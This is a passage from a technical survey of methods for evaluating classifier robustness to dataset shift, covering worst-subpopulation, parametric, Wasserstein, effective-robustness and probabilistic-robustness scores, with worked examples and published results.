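*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, first posted in 2020 and published in 2021) addresses this by letting the user fix the distribution of some variables and vary the distribution of others given the fixed ones. For example, the mix of patients can stay the same while clinical practice changes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the worst-subpopulation score with the added constraint that the distribution of the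 fixed variables must not change.

To calculate the score, one takes the worst fraction α separately for each value of the fixed variables, then averages the results in the original proportions. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older, and doctors order a blood test for half of the patients in each age group. A classifier has these error rates:

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 2% | 6% |
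| Older patients | 30% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 19.5%. If both age and testing can shift and α is 0.5, the worst subpopulation consists of all the older patients, and the score is 35%. If the age mix is fixed, the worst change is that doctors stop ordering the test, and the score is the average of 6% and 40%, or 23%. A hospital that expects its testing policy to change but not its age mix should use the 23% score.

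Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria applied the method to a real medical risk prediction task. They could use it to examine changes in clinical practice while holding the patient population fixed, which earlier methods could not represent. The experiment shows that researchers can use the method to ask a more specific question, but not that hospitals would adopt the worst-case practices it finds.

Estimation is now harder because the threshold for the worst fraction α varies with the fixed variables. When there are many of these variables, the evaluator must estimate the threshold as a function, in addition to the conditional risk. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria describe their estimator as debiased, but researchers dispute whether it is. A debiased estimator must be insensitive to small errors in both the predicted losses and the thresholds. Otherwise, slow learning in the first stage can shift the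 estimate by more than its confidence interval allows for. The dispute affects how far one can trust an estimated score and its interval, but not the definition of the score.

### Parametric shifts

Even when some variables are held fixed, the others may change in implausible ways. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the worst 20% can correspond to a hospital that tests only healthy patients.

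Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are ill. Doctors order a test for 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Among the ill, a classifier is wrong on 10% of those tested and 60% of those not tested. Among the healthy, it is wrong on 30% of those tested and 5% of those not tested. Its overall error rate is 10%.

We can now fix the proportions of ill and healthy patients and let testing shift, with α = 0.2. The cap allows any kind of patient to become up to five times as common. In the worst case, doctors test none of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones, and the error rate is 26%. That bound is valid, although no hospital would test patients this way.

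Thams and colleagues instead describe each shift by a change δ in the parameters of a mechanism, here the rule that determines who gets tested. One choice is to add the same δ to every patient's log-odds of being tested. Doctors then order more tests if δ is positive and fewer if it is negative, but at every δ ill patients remain more likely to be tested than healthy ones. The next table gives the resulting error rates, and its last column shows an approximation that the method uses.

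| δ | Ill patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Error rate | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16.6% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| −1 | 59.5% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 91.6% | 23.2% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 69.1% | 19.9% | 21.4% |

If the user allows δ to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst case is 11.5%, less than half the score of 26% above. The lower figure is the worst case over a narrower set of changes, not a better estimate of the same quantity. Its reliability depends on whether the user is right that testing will change in this way.

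With one binary variable, the error rate at each δ is easy to calculate. With many variables, one could estimate it by weighting each original example by its density ratio, but the ratios for the separate variables multiply. If five variables shift and each makes a certain patient's value four times as likely, that patient's weight is 4⁵ = 1,024, and a few such patients dominate the estimate. Finding the worst δ is also difficult, because the loss can rise and fall several times as δ changes.

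Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss for small shifts by a quadratic function:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is a list of parameter changes, g contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0, and the matrix H contains its curvatures there. For shifts in an exponential family, a broad class that includes the binary and normal distributions, one can estimate g and H from the original data. When δ is added to a variable's log-odds, as here, the slope is the average covariance between the variable and the loss among examples with the same values of the variables that influence that variable.

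In the testing example, more testing reduces errors on ill patients and increases errors on healthy ones. These effects contribute −0.016 and +0.018 to the slope, so they nearly cancel. The curvature is 0.024, which gives an approximate error rate of 0.10 + 0.002δ + 0.012δ². Because of the quadratic term, a large change in testing policy in either direction increases the error rate, although the slope alone suggests that the policy hardly matters.

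The user sets a limit on the length of δ, and the worst case is the largest value of the quadratic within that limit. Finding it is a non-convex problem, but efficient algorithms exist. Thams and colleagues also bound the approximation error. They applied the method to a classifier that infers gender from photographs and found it sensitive to shifts in non-causal attributes, which are traits that tend to accompany gender in the images.

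The approximation becomes unreliable as shifts grow. In the table it is accurate at δ = ±1, but at δ = −3 it overestimates the error rate by almost six points. The user must also know which variables influence which, and choose a form for each shift. A hospital that stopped testing one group of patients would not fit the single-δ model above.

Shifts in different variables are also hard to compare. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a test multiplies its odds by about 2.7, while adding 1 to blood pressure means something quite different. The limit on the length of δ treats the two shifts as equally large unless the user rescales them, and the worst direction can depend on the scaling.

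### Simulated shifts and shifts already under way

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) avoids the small-shift approximation by generating new data. The method learns a graph of which variables influence which and fits an equation to each relationship. It then strengthens or weakens a chosen relationship by multiplying its coefficient by 1 + δ, simulates a dataset from the altered equations, and tests the classifier on it. The classifier's "breaking point" is the shift at which its performance becomes unacceptable.

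Large shifts pose no special problem for this method, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated data are. Before using a simulator, the researchers check that it reproduces each variable's distribution and the relationships between variables, and that a classifier performs about as well on simulated data as on real data. These checks cover only the original distribution, so they cannot confirm that the simulator stays accurate after a shift. The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, and that the equations are linear, or logistic for categorical variables.

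The method multiplies coefficients, and a coefficient of zero stays zero, so it can strengthen an existing misleading association but can't create one. The user chooses which relationships to change, whereas Thams and colleagues search for the worst combination. Lafrance and colleagues report that their simulations on a survey of mental health among technology workers exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitoring did not reveal.

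Once a classifier is in use at a new site, data from that site can replace some of these assumptions. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a test called SHIFT that compares the old and new data. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable increase in loss, and SHIFT checks whether loss has risen by more than that amount in any subgroup above the minimum size. In one of their examples, a model's accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. The overall drop is only two points, but if all of it occurs in a subgroup that makes up 10% of the patients at both hospitals, accuracy in that subgroup has dropped by 20 points.

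SHIFT tests two causes separately. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. In an outcome shift, the same inputs go with different outcomes, for example because doctors have begun to record a disease differently. The worst-subpopulation score does not cover outcome shifts, even if Z contains every input, because it assumes that the conditional risk stays the same. SHIFT can detect failures caused by outcome shifts, but only with labelled examples from the new site.

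If the test finds an affected subgroup, a second stage looks for a small set of variables that could explain the decline, and keeps every explanation that its tests don't reject. In experiments on real data, Singh and colleagues used the results to choose targeted corrections that improved performance. With few examples, the tests reject few explanations, so a small hospital may have a long list of possible causes for an expert to check.

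## From 2020: error when inputs can be moved a limited distance

Most of the scores so far let the adversary change only how common each kind of example is, but a new scanner changes the films themselves. A Wasserstein uncertainty set can include such changes because it lets probability move to inputs that are absent from the data, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. The equivalence theorem requires an adversary who can only reweight examples, so it does not apply here, even though the score still uses the 0-1 loss.

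The worst-case error now depends on both the error rate and how far the correctly classified examples are from inputs that the classifier gets wrong. One minus this error is the Wasserstein robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of p.

### Why distance matters

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which an f-divergence is a poor measure of how close distributions are. A device with poor contrast records an image, so the black pixels come out lighter and the white ones darker. They compare the distribution of grey levels in the recording with those of the true image and a third image, which is too dark to show much detail. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the recording is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any Kullback-Leibler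 ball around the recording that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so the true image is closer by that measure.

An f-divergence compares the share of pixels at each grey level separately, so its value is the same whether the pixels missing from one level reappear one level away or a hundred levels away.

To score a classifier, the evaluator has to choose a distance between whole inputs. For images, common choices are the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean length of all the changes together. The label must stay the same when an input moves, so the evaluator treats any change of label as an infinite distance. In the simplest version, ε is the most that inputs can move on average over all the data.

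### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, a paper first posted in 2020, showed how to calculate the worst case on a finite dataset. Let d_i be the distance from example i to the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong if it had the same label. If the classifier already gets example i wrong, d_i is 0. If the example has weight p_i, the adversary can turn any part v_i of that weight into errors at a cost of d_i × v_i. Then

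worst-case error = the largest value of Σ v_i,

where 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i and Σ d_i v_i ≤ ε.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled with the most valuable load and the items can be divided. Equal amounts of probability are equally valuable to the adversary, so it should start with the examples that need the least movement. Existing errors need none, and after those it should move the correctly classified examples closest to an error. If the budget runs out partway through an example, only part of that example's probability moves.

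Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and classifier 4 gets one of them wrong. The other nine lie at distance 1 from an error, so moving one of them completely uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of the adversary's budget. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can add one error, and the worst-case error is 0.2. Classifier 5 also gets one example wrong, but its other nine lie at distance 0.2. Moving each one uses 0.02 of the budget, so the adversary can add five errors and raise the worst-case error to 0.6. The two classifiers would tie under any f-divergence. Classifier 6 in the following table gets two examples wrong, and its other eight lie at distance 1.

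| | Error rate | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 4 | 10% | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifier 5 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Classifier 6 | 20% | 22% | 30% | 50% |

Classifier 6 makes twice as many errors as classifier 5 on the original data but has a lower worst-case error once ε exceeds 0.025. As with structural adversarial risk, the ranking can depend on the radius.

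For very small budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error is the error rate plus ε/η, where η is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. The best classifier then has the fewest errors and, among classifiers with equally few, the largest η. On a test set of 10,000 equally weighted images, however, the formula holds only up to a budget of η/10,000, which is so small that it does little more than break ties between equally accurate classifiers.

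At larger budgets many examples count. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when

ρ × (average distance of the nearest fraction ρ of examples) ≥ ε.

The average in this condition is a CVaR of the distances to an error, not of the losses. For classifier 5, the nearest 60% of examples are the one already misclassified, at distance 0, and five at distance 0.2. Their average distance is 1/6, and 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, the budget at which the worst-case error was 0.6.

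For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, the distance d_i of a correct example is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector. An evaluator can therefore compute every d_i exactly, sort them and calculate the score. Training a linear classifier to minimise the worst-case error amounts to minimising a penalty on the weights plus the average ramp loss, which is 1 for an error and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1. This objective is not convex, so training could stop at a poor solution, but in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments standard methods appeared to find the best one. Neural networks have no such formula for d_i, so an evaluator has to estimate their scores.

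### Average budgets and fixed limits

The usual test for altered inputs sets the same distance limit, ε, for every input. An image counts as an error if the classifier gets any image within ε of it wrong. This test is a special case of the Wasserstein score. The Wasserstein distance of order p raises each distance moved to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Larger values of p give more weight to long moves. At p = ∞, which corresponds to the usual test, only the longest move counts.

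Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the worst-case error at p = ∞ equals the error in the fixed-limit test. They also show that any smaller p with the same budget gives an error at least as high. The knapsack calculation still works for finite p if one replaces each d_i with d_i^p and ε with ε^p. With a budget of 0.1, the worst-case errors are:

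| | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 4 (correct examples at distance 1) | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| Classifier 5 (correct examples at distance 0.2) | 10% | 35% | 60% |

The fixed-limit test does not distinguish the two classifiers at this budget, because neither has a correctly classified example within 0.1 of an error. At a limit of 0.2, classifier 5 fails on every example, while classifier 4 still has an error rate of 10%. A finite p gives a more gradual score because the adversary can leave some images unchanged and move others farther.

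A drawback is that some images can then move a long way. A common limit for changes to a pixel is 8/255 of the full brightness range. If that is the average budget at p = 1, the adversary can leave 90% of the images unchanged and alter every pixel of the rest by 80/255, almost a third of the range. At p = 2, the same tenth of the images could move by about 25/255. An image that has changed by a third of the range may no longer match its label, but the score is still calculated as if it did.

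One can use the fixed-limit test to bound the error under an average budget. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that

error after an average shift of μ ≤ error with a fixed limit of R + μ/R.

If the average distance moved is at most μ, then at most a fraction μ/R of the data can move farther than R. All of those points could become errors, and the fixed-limit test bounds the errors among the rest, so the total error is at most the fixed-limit error at R plus μ/R. This holds for every R, so the user can choose the R that gives the lowest bound. With μ = 0.1, the bound for classifier 4 approaches 0.1 + 0.1/1 = 0.2 as R approaches 1 from below, and the bound for classifier 5 approaches 0.1 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.6 as R approaches 0.2 from below. Both values match the exact answers.

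The bound is sometimes looser. In one experiment, the researchers drew 500 random points from a disk, enclosed them in the smallest convex region, and bounded the chance that a new point from a slightly shifted distribution would fall outside the region. The bound was 20.9%, but under the most harmful shift they constructed, the chance was only 11.8%. The bound is also uninformative when μ is as large as R, because μ/R is then 1.

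Some of the worst-case error may be unavoidable. If a film of an ill patient and a film of a healthy one are less than 2ε apart, some image lies within ε of both. The classifier can give that image only one label, so at least one of the two films counts as an error in the fixed-limit test. Pydi and Jog derive the lowest error that any two-class classifier can reach from how much of the two classes can be paired in this way. They found values above zero for CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, so at those limits no classifier could be perfect even on its training images. The Wasserstein score, like worst-group accuracy, does not separate this unavoidable error from error that a better classifier could remove.

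### Cross-entropy can reverse the ranking

Cross-entropy can be lower for a model that is always wrong than for one that is always right, so worst-case cross-entropy is an unreliable way to rank models, even though it is easier to optimise than the 0-1 loss.

Suppose there are ten classes. For every input within the adversary's reach, model A assigns a probability of 0.19 to the correct class and 0.09 to each of the others, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy of about 1.66. For every such input, model B assigns 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to one wrong class, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only about 0.80. Cross-entropy and error rank the two models in opposite orders even on the original data, without an adversary.

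A separate question is which losses are suitable for training. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) asked when driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error to its minimum, for two classes and when each input can be moved up to a fixed distance. Many convex losses, including the logistic loss, have this property without an adversary, but no convex loss has it when there is one.

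In their counterexample, every input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and the limit is so large that the adversary can move any input to any other. A model that outputs 0 everywhere, which they count as one fixed label, is wrong half the time, and no model can do better. A model that outputs a tiny positive number at a single input and a tiny negative number everywhere else has a worst-case error of 100%, because the adversary can always move an input to one where the output has the wrong sign. But as those outputs shrink towards 0, the worst-case logistic loss approaches its lowest possible value. Training could therefore bring the loss close to its minimum while the worst-case error is 100%.

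Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a continuous loss φ that never increases with the margin m avoids this exactly when the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is below φ(0) for some m. The ramp loss meets this condition because it is 0 at a margin of 1 and 1 at a margin of −1, so the average is ½, which is below its value of 1 at a margin of 0.

Even the ramp loss can misrank two trained models. Suppose one model is right on every reachable input with a margin of 0.1, and another is wrong on half of the data and right on the other half with a margin of at least 1. Their worst-case ramp losses are 0.9 and 0.5, so the second model ranks higher. Comparing trained models requires counting their errors, because their margins are fixed. A loss that is unsuitable for this comparison can still be sound for training, where the learner can increase the margins.

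### Measurements on image classifiers

Because no one can check every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a large image dataset, researchers use optimisation to search the ball for a distribution that lowers accuracy as much as possible. The accuracy on any distribution they find is an upper bound on the robust accuracy. The true value may be lower, because the optimisation can miss worse distributions.

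The gap can be large. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) evaluates leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to withstand small changes to their inputs. The table shows their average accuracies on CIFAR-10. The budget is the same within each row, and the last two columns are two estimates of the same quantity.

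| Distance and budget | p = ∞ | p = 2, best search | p = 2, weaker search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% | 79.00% |
| Euclidean length, ½ | 75.78% | 61.69% | 78.69% |

Robust accuracy at p = 2 cannot exceed that at p = ∞ with the same budget, so the figures of 79.00% and 78.69% are far too high. Bai and colleagues explain that the weaker search used an objective designed for fixed limits, which doesn't suit a budget that can go to some images and not others. For example, changing an image that the classifier already gets wrong does not lower accuracy further. An evaluator who had run only this search would have overestimated the first row's accuracy at p = 2 by at least 33 points. The 45.46% is also an upper bound that a better search might lower.

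A lower bound would show how much the searches miss. Bai and colleagues derive an approximate one from the slope of the loss. For 100 images and a small network, computing it and a quick upper bound took about half a second, while the standard fixed-limit test took more than three minutes. The approximate bound is reliable only for small budgets. At 8/255, it exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks, which is impossible for a true lower bound.

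In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) obtain a guarantee by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise makes nearby inputs hard for the classifier to distinguish, so its expected accuracy cannot differ much between them. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and Euclidean distance, an average shift of σ/10 lowers expected accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, a shift of σ/2 by at most 20, and a shift of σ by at most 38. The guarantee holds for any network and any shift within the budget, but it applies only to the classifier with added noise, and a larger σ requires it to recognise noisier images.

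### Are the worst shifts realistic?

The Wasserstein score distinguishes models with the same error rate by how close their correct answers are to being wrong. It measures distance on the inputs, so it also avoids the scaling problem of the hierarchical sets described earlier, whose radius depended on each network's internal representation.

But its values are no less pessimistic than the f-divergence score's. In the example with ten points, an average move of 0.1 raised the error rate from 10% to 60%. The bound is correct for the whole ball, but the worst distribution in it is again tailored to the classifier. The adversary moves each image towards its nearest error, for example by brightening a corner of one and darkening an edge of another. A new camera would change all the images in much the same way and would not favour the directions in which the classifier is weak. Random perturbations,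 which a later group of metrics uses, do not favour these directions either.

The ball can also be too small to include ordinary changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising all of them by 0.1 makes the picture somewhat brighter, but most people would still recognise it. The Euclidean length of this change is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the budget of ½ in the table above. Measured by the largest pixel change, it is about three times the budget of 8/255. A model's score at these budgets therefore doesn't determine how well it classifies slightly overexposed photographs.

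One remedy is to choose a distance that fits the expected change. Kumar and colleagues do this for colour, hue, and brightness and saturation. For a colour shift, they multiply the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of three adjustable numbers, then rescale the image. The distance is the length of the vector formed by these three numbers, and any image that such a shift cannot produce is infinitely far away. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's actual accuracy under random shifts of the same kind. The guarantee does not cover blur or a new background, so the user again has to know in advance what will change.

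Results on real datasets are another reason to be cautious about pixel distance. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, a category that includes adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts.

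## From 2020: accuracy under observed or randomly drawn shifts

An evaluator can also test a classifier without an adversary, on shifts that have already happened or on shifts drawn at random. The simplest score of this kind is accuracy on a second test set collected differently from the first. Such a shift is realistic, but high accuracy on the second set need not mean that a model handles the shift itself better than other models, because a model that recognises objects better in general usually does better on both sets.

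### Effective robustness

In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed to correct for this with a score called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary accuracy. The expected value comes from a curve fitted to a group of baseline models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the curve as

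logit(expected accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the log-odds of x, and linear regression on the baseline models gives w and b. On this scale the expected accuracy cannot fall below 0 or exceed 100%, and the baseline models often lie close to a straight line.

Suppose w is 1 and b is −ln 2, which means the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so its expected odds on the shifted data are 1.5 to 1, which is an accuracy of 60%.

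| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Model B | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4.0 points |
| Model C | 90% | 80% | 81.8% | −1.8 points |
| Model D | 60% | 50% | 42.9% | +7.1 points |

Model D has the highest effective robustness but the lowest shifted accuracy, and model C is the best choice for classifying the shifted data. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a training method helps with the shift beyond its effect on general accuracy. It can mislead even then, because a method that turned model A into model D would gain seven points of effective robustness while losing accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, and argue that a good method should improve both.

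They tested their 204 ImageNet models on three types of natural shift. Some test sets came from new collection efforts or showed the objects in other forms, such as sketches. Others required a model to label neighbouring video frames correctly, and one consisted of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. On the video frames, most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness, though a few did on one of the test sets. Among models with more than 76% ordinary accuracy, the main ones to show effective robustness on the new collections had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. Some models with extra data still stayed on the curve.

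Some researchers now use "effective robustness" for a different quantity, such as the ratio of shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026). On the curve above, this ratio rises from 0.80 for a baseline model with 75% ordinary accuracy to 0.91 for one with 90%, so it still depends on ordinary accuracy, which the 2020 definition was meant to correct for. The 2026 study also compares models at matched ordinary accuracy, which avoids the problem.

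### When shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports that the pattern behind the curve, a strong correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, holds for a wide range of models. The tasks included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic test of how well models judge an object's pose.

If every model lay exactly on a rising curve, all of them would have an effective robustness of 0, and shifted accuracy would rank them exactly as the error rate does. This resembles the equivalence theorem, but the theorem holds for any two deterministic classifiers on any data, whereas the curve is a regularity among the models that people train and the test sets they collect. A classifier that memorised the ordinary test set and guessed on all other inputs would not lie on the curve.

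Less contrived classifiers can break it too. Suppose a network that uses only an object's shape correctly classifies 85% of both ordinary and shifted images, while one that uses only the background correctly classifies 95% of ordinary images and 50% of shifted ones. Among such networks, higher accuracy on ordinary images goes with lower accuracy on shifted ones.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied models that detect tumours in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. Among models that shared a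 starting network, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. Ordinary accuracy differed little among the models with standard training, but the pattern was clear among the more varied models trained with the penalty.

The inverse correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after the shift disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the standard models with ten passes and put all ten starting networks on one plot. They think earlier studies missed inverse correlations in the same way, by comparing different architectures and looking at too narrow a range of models. They found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. When the correlation is inverse, a developer who picks the training checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy can discard the one that would have worked best after the shift.

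Wrong labels can also turn the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this in an experiment with coloured digits when networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation stayed positive when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

A positive correlation over a whole test set can hide negative correlations in subsets of it. Suppose the background is harmless in 80% of the shifted images and misleading in the other 20%. One model is right on 70% of the harmless images and 50% of the misleading ones, while a second is right on 85% of the harmless images and 30% of the misleading ones. The second has higher overall accuracy, 74% against 66%, but does much worse on the misleading images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution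 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets and found them. Searching many subsets will turn up some negative correlations by chance, so it matters that the subsets they found were coherent kinds of image.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy appears because popular benchmarks leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If they are right, the trend is weak evidence that accurate models are robust to spurious correlations.

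### Which models and which test set define the line

CLIP was the best-known success under this score. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that its models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts. These models learned from captioned images without training on ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet was the ordinary test set only for the models they were compared with.

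Shi and colleagues found that the choice of ordinary test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by ImageNet's procedure, as the shifted data. With ImageNet as the ordinary test set, the YFCC models generally lay above the line for ImageNet models. The ImageNet models mostly lay above the line for YFCC models when held-out YFCC images were used instead. Each group did relatively badly on the test set that matched the other group's training data, so the line predicted low accuracy for it on the shifted data, which made it look more robust.

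Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary test sets at once:

logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on set 2) + b.

The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted versions of ImageNet, in percentage points. LAION-15M is another set of captioned images.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only ordinary set | Both ordinary sets |
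|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the advantage disappears with two ordinary test sets. The table also shows that the score depends on the baseline. The ImageNet models are almost the same in both comparisons, but they average −1.57 in one and −5.05 in the other, largely because the regression also includes the models they are compared with. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, a single line explained only 22% of the variation in the LAION comparison, while the two-set formula explained 98%.

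Training on captioned images can help a model even when its effective robustness is zero. If LAION contains more drawings than ImageNet, accuracy on LAION images partly measures skill with drawings, and the formula attributes the advantage to the training data. The model still recognises more drawings, which matters to a user who needs to classify them.

Some gains remained after the correction. WiSE-FT, the parameter-averaging method from the satellite-image study, gave LAION models 8.3 points of effective robustness when measured with one ordinary set and 4.7 with two. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear. Their method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data.

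### Recent image and language models

A single effective robustness score can average together strengths on some visual factors and weaknesses on others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) calculated the score separately for ten factors. CLIP models scored higher than other ImageNet models on six, including colour and texture, but lower when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible.

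*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add shifts such as snow to pictures gradually. It tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 shifts at five levels of severity, and the ranking of the classifiers changed with both the type of shift and its severity. A test set with one level of snow could therefore favour a model that does worse in heavier snow. A strong enough generated shift can erase the object, so the team filtered the images. Their filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class, along with 12% of the valid ones. An earlier filter removed 36% of the valid images, particularly the hard ones, which made a standard network look more robust than it was.

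Success on artificial shifts still carries over poorly to real-world data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a small network's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world datasets. Large pretrained models also did well on the controlled datasets but often less well on the real-world ones.

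For language models, the closest counterpart to the line relates losses instead of accuracies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 training checkpoints and found that a model's loss on a test task follows a curve of the form

test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses attainable with the given training data, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture moved it very little, even between transformers and Mamba, which processes text in a quite different way. Two models with the same training data and the same training loss should therefore have nearly the same test loss, whatever their design. This agrees with the image results, where differences in training data explained most of the apparent robustness.

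The finding does not show how accuracy behaves. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one Mamba model never did better than chance, although its loss followed the curve closely. The models the team trained itself had only about 420 million parameters. It is also unclear which shifted test set would represent chatbot use. According to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), nobody had previously measured how users' prompts shift naturally after a model is released and how this affects the model.

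### Probabilistic robustness

An evaluator can generate shifted data instead of collecting it, by altering each input at random. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the fixed-limit test of the previous section, which counts an image as an error if any permitted change makes the classifier wrong. The user chooses a distribution of perturbations, for example uniform over all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, and a tolerance ρ. An image then counts as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of the random perturbations make the classifier wrong.

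Suppose there are five images, and the classifier is wrong on 0%, 0.5%, 3%, 20% and 60% of their perturbed versions.

| Tolerance ρ | Images that count as errors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 2 | 40% |
| 1% | 3 | 60% |
| 0 | 4 | 80% |

At ρ = 0, the score is the worst case over perturbations, except that failures with probability zero don't count. At ρ = 50%, an image counts as an error if the classifier is wrong on most versions of it. The resulting error rate is close but not equal to the average error over all images and perturbations, which is 16.7% here.

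The equivalence theorem does not imply that this score follows the ordinary error rate, because the score depends on how the classifier behaves around each image. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the score and the error rate gave different rankings. The methods included DALE, an adversarial training method, and their own PRL, which trains on each image's CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of random perturbations.

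| Accuracy (%) | Original images | ρ = 10% | ρ = 1% | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 86.35 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 83.77 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| PRL | 93.82 | 91.45 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

ERM has the highest accuracy on the original images but falls behind DALE at a tolerance of 1%. PRL is almost as accurate as ERM on the original images and leads at both tolerances, yet an adversary can make it fail on more than 99% of the images. A network can thus classify an image correctly under at least 99% of random changes even when an attacker can find a change that makes it fail.

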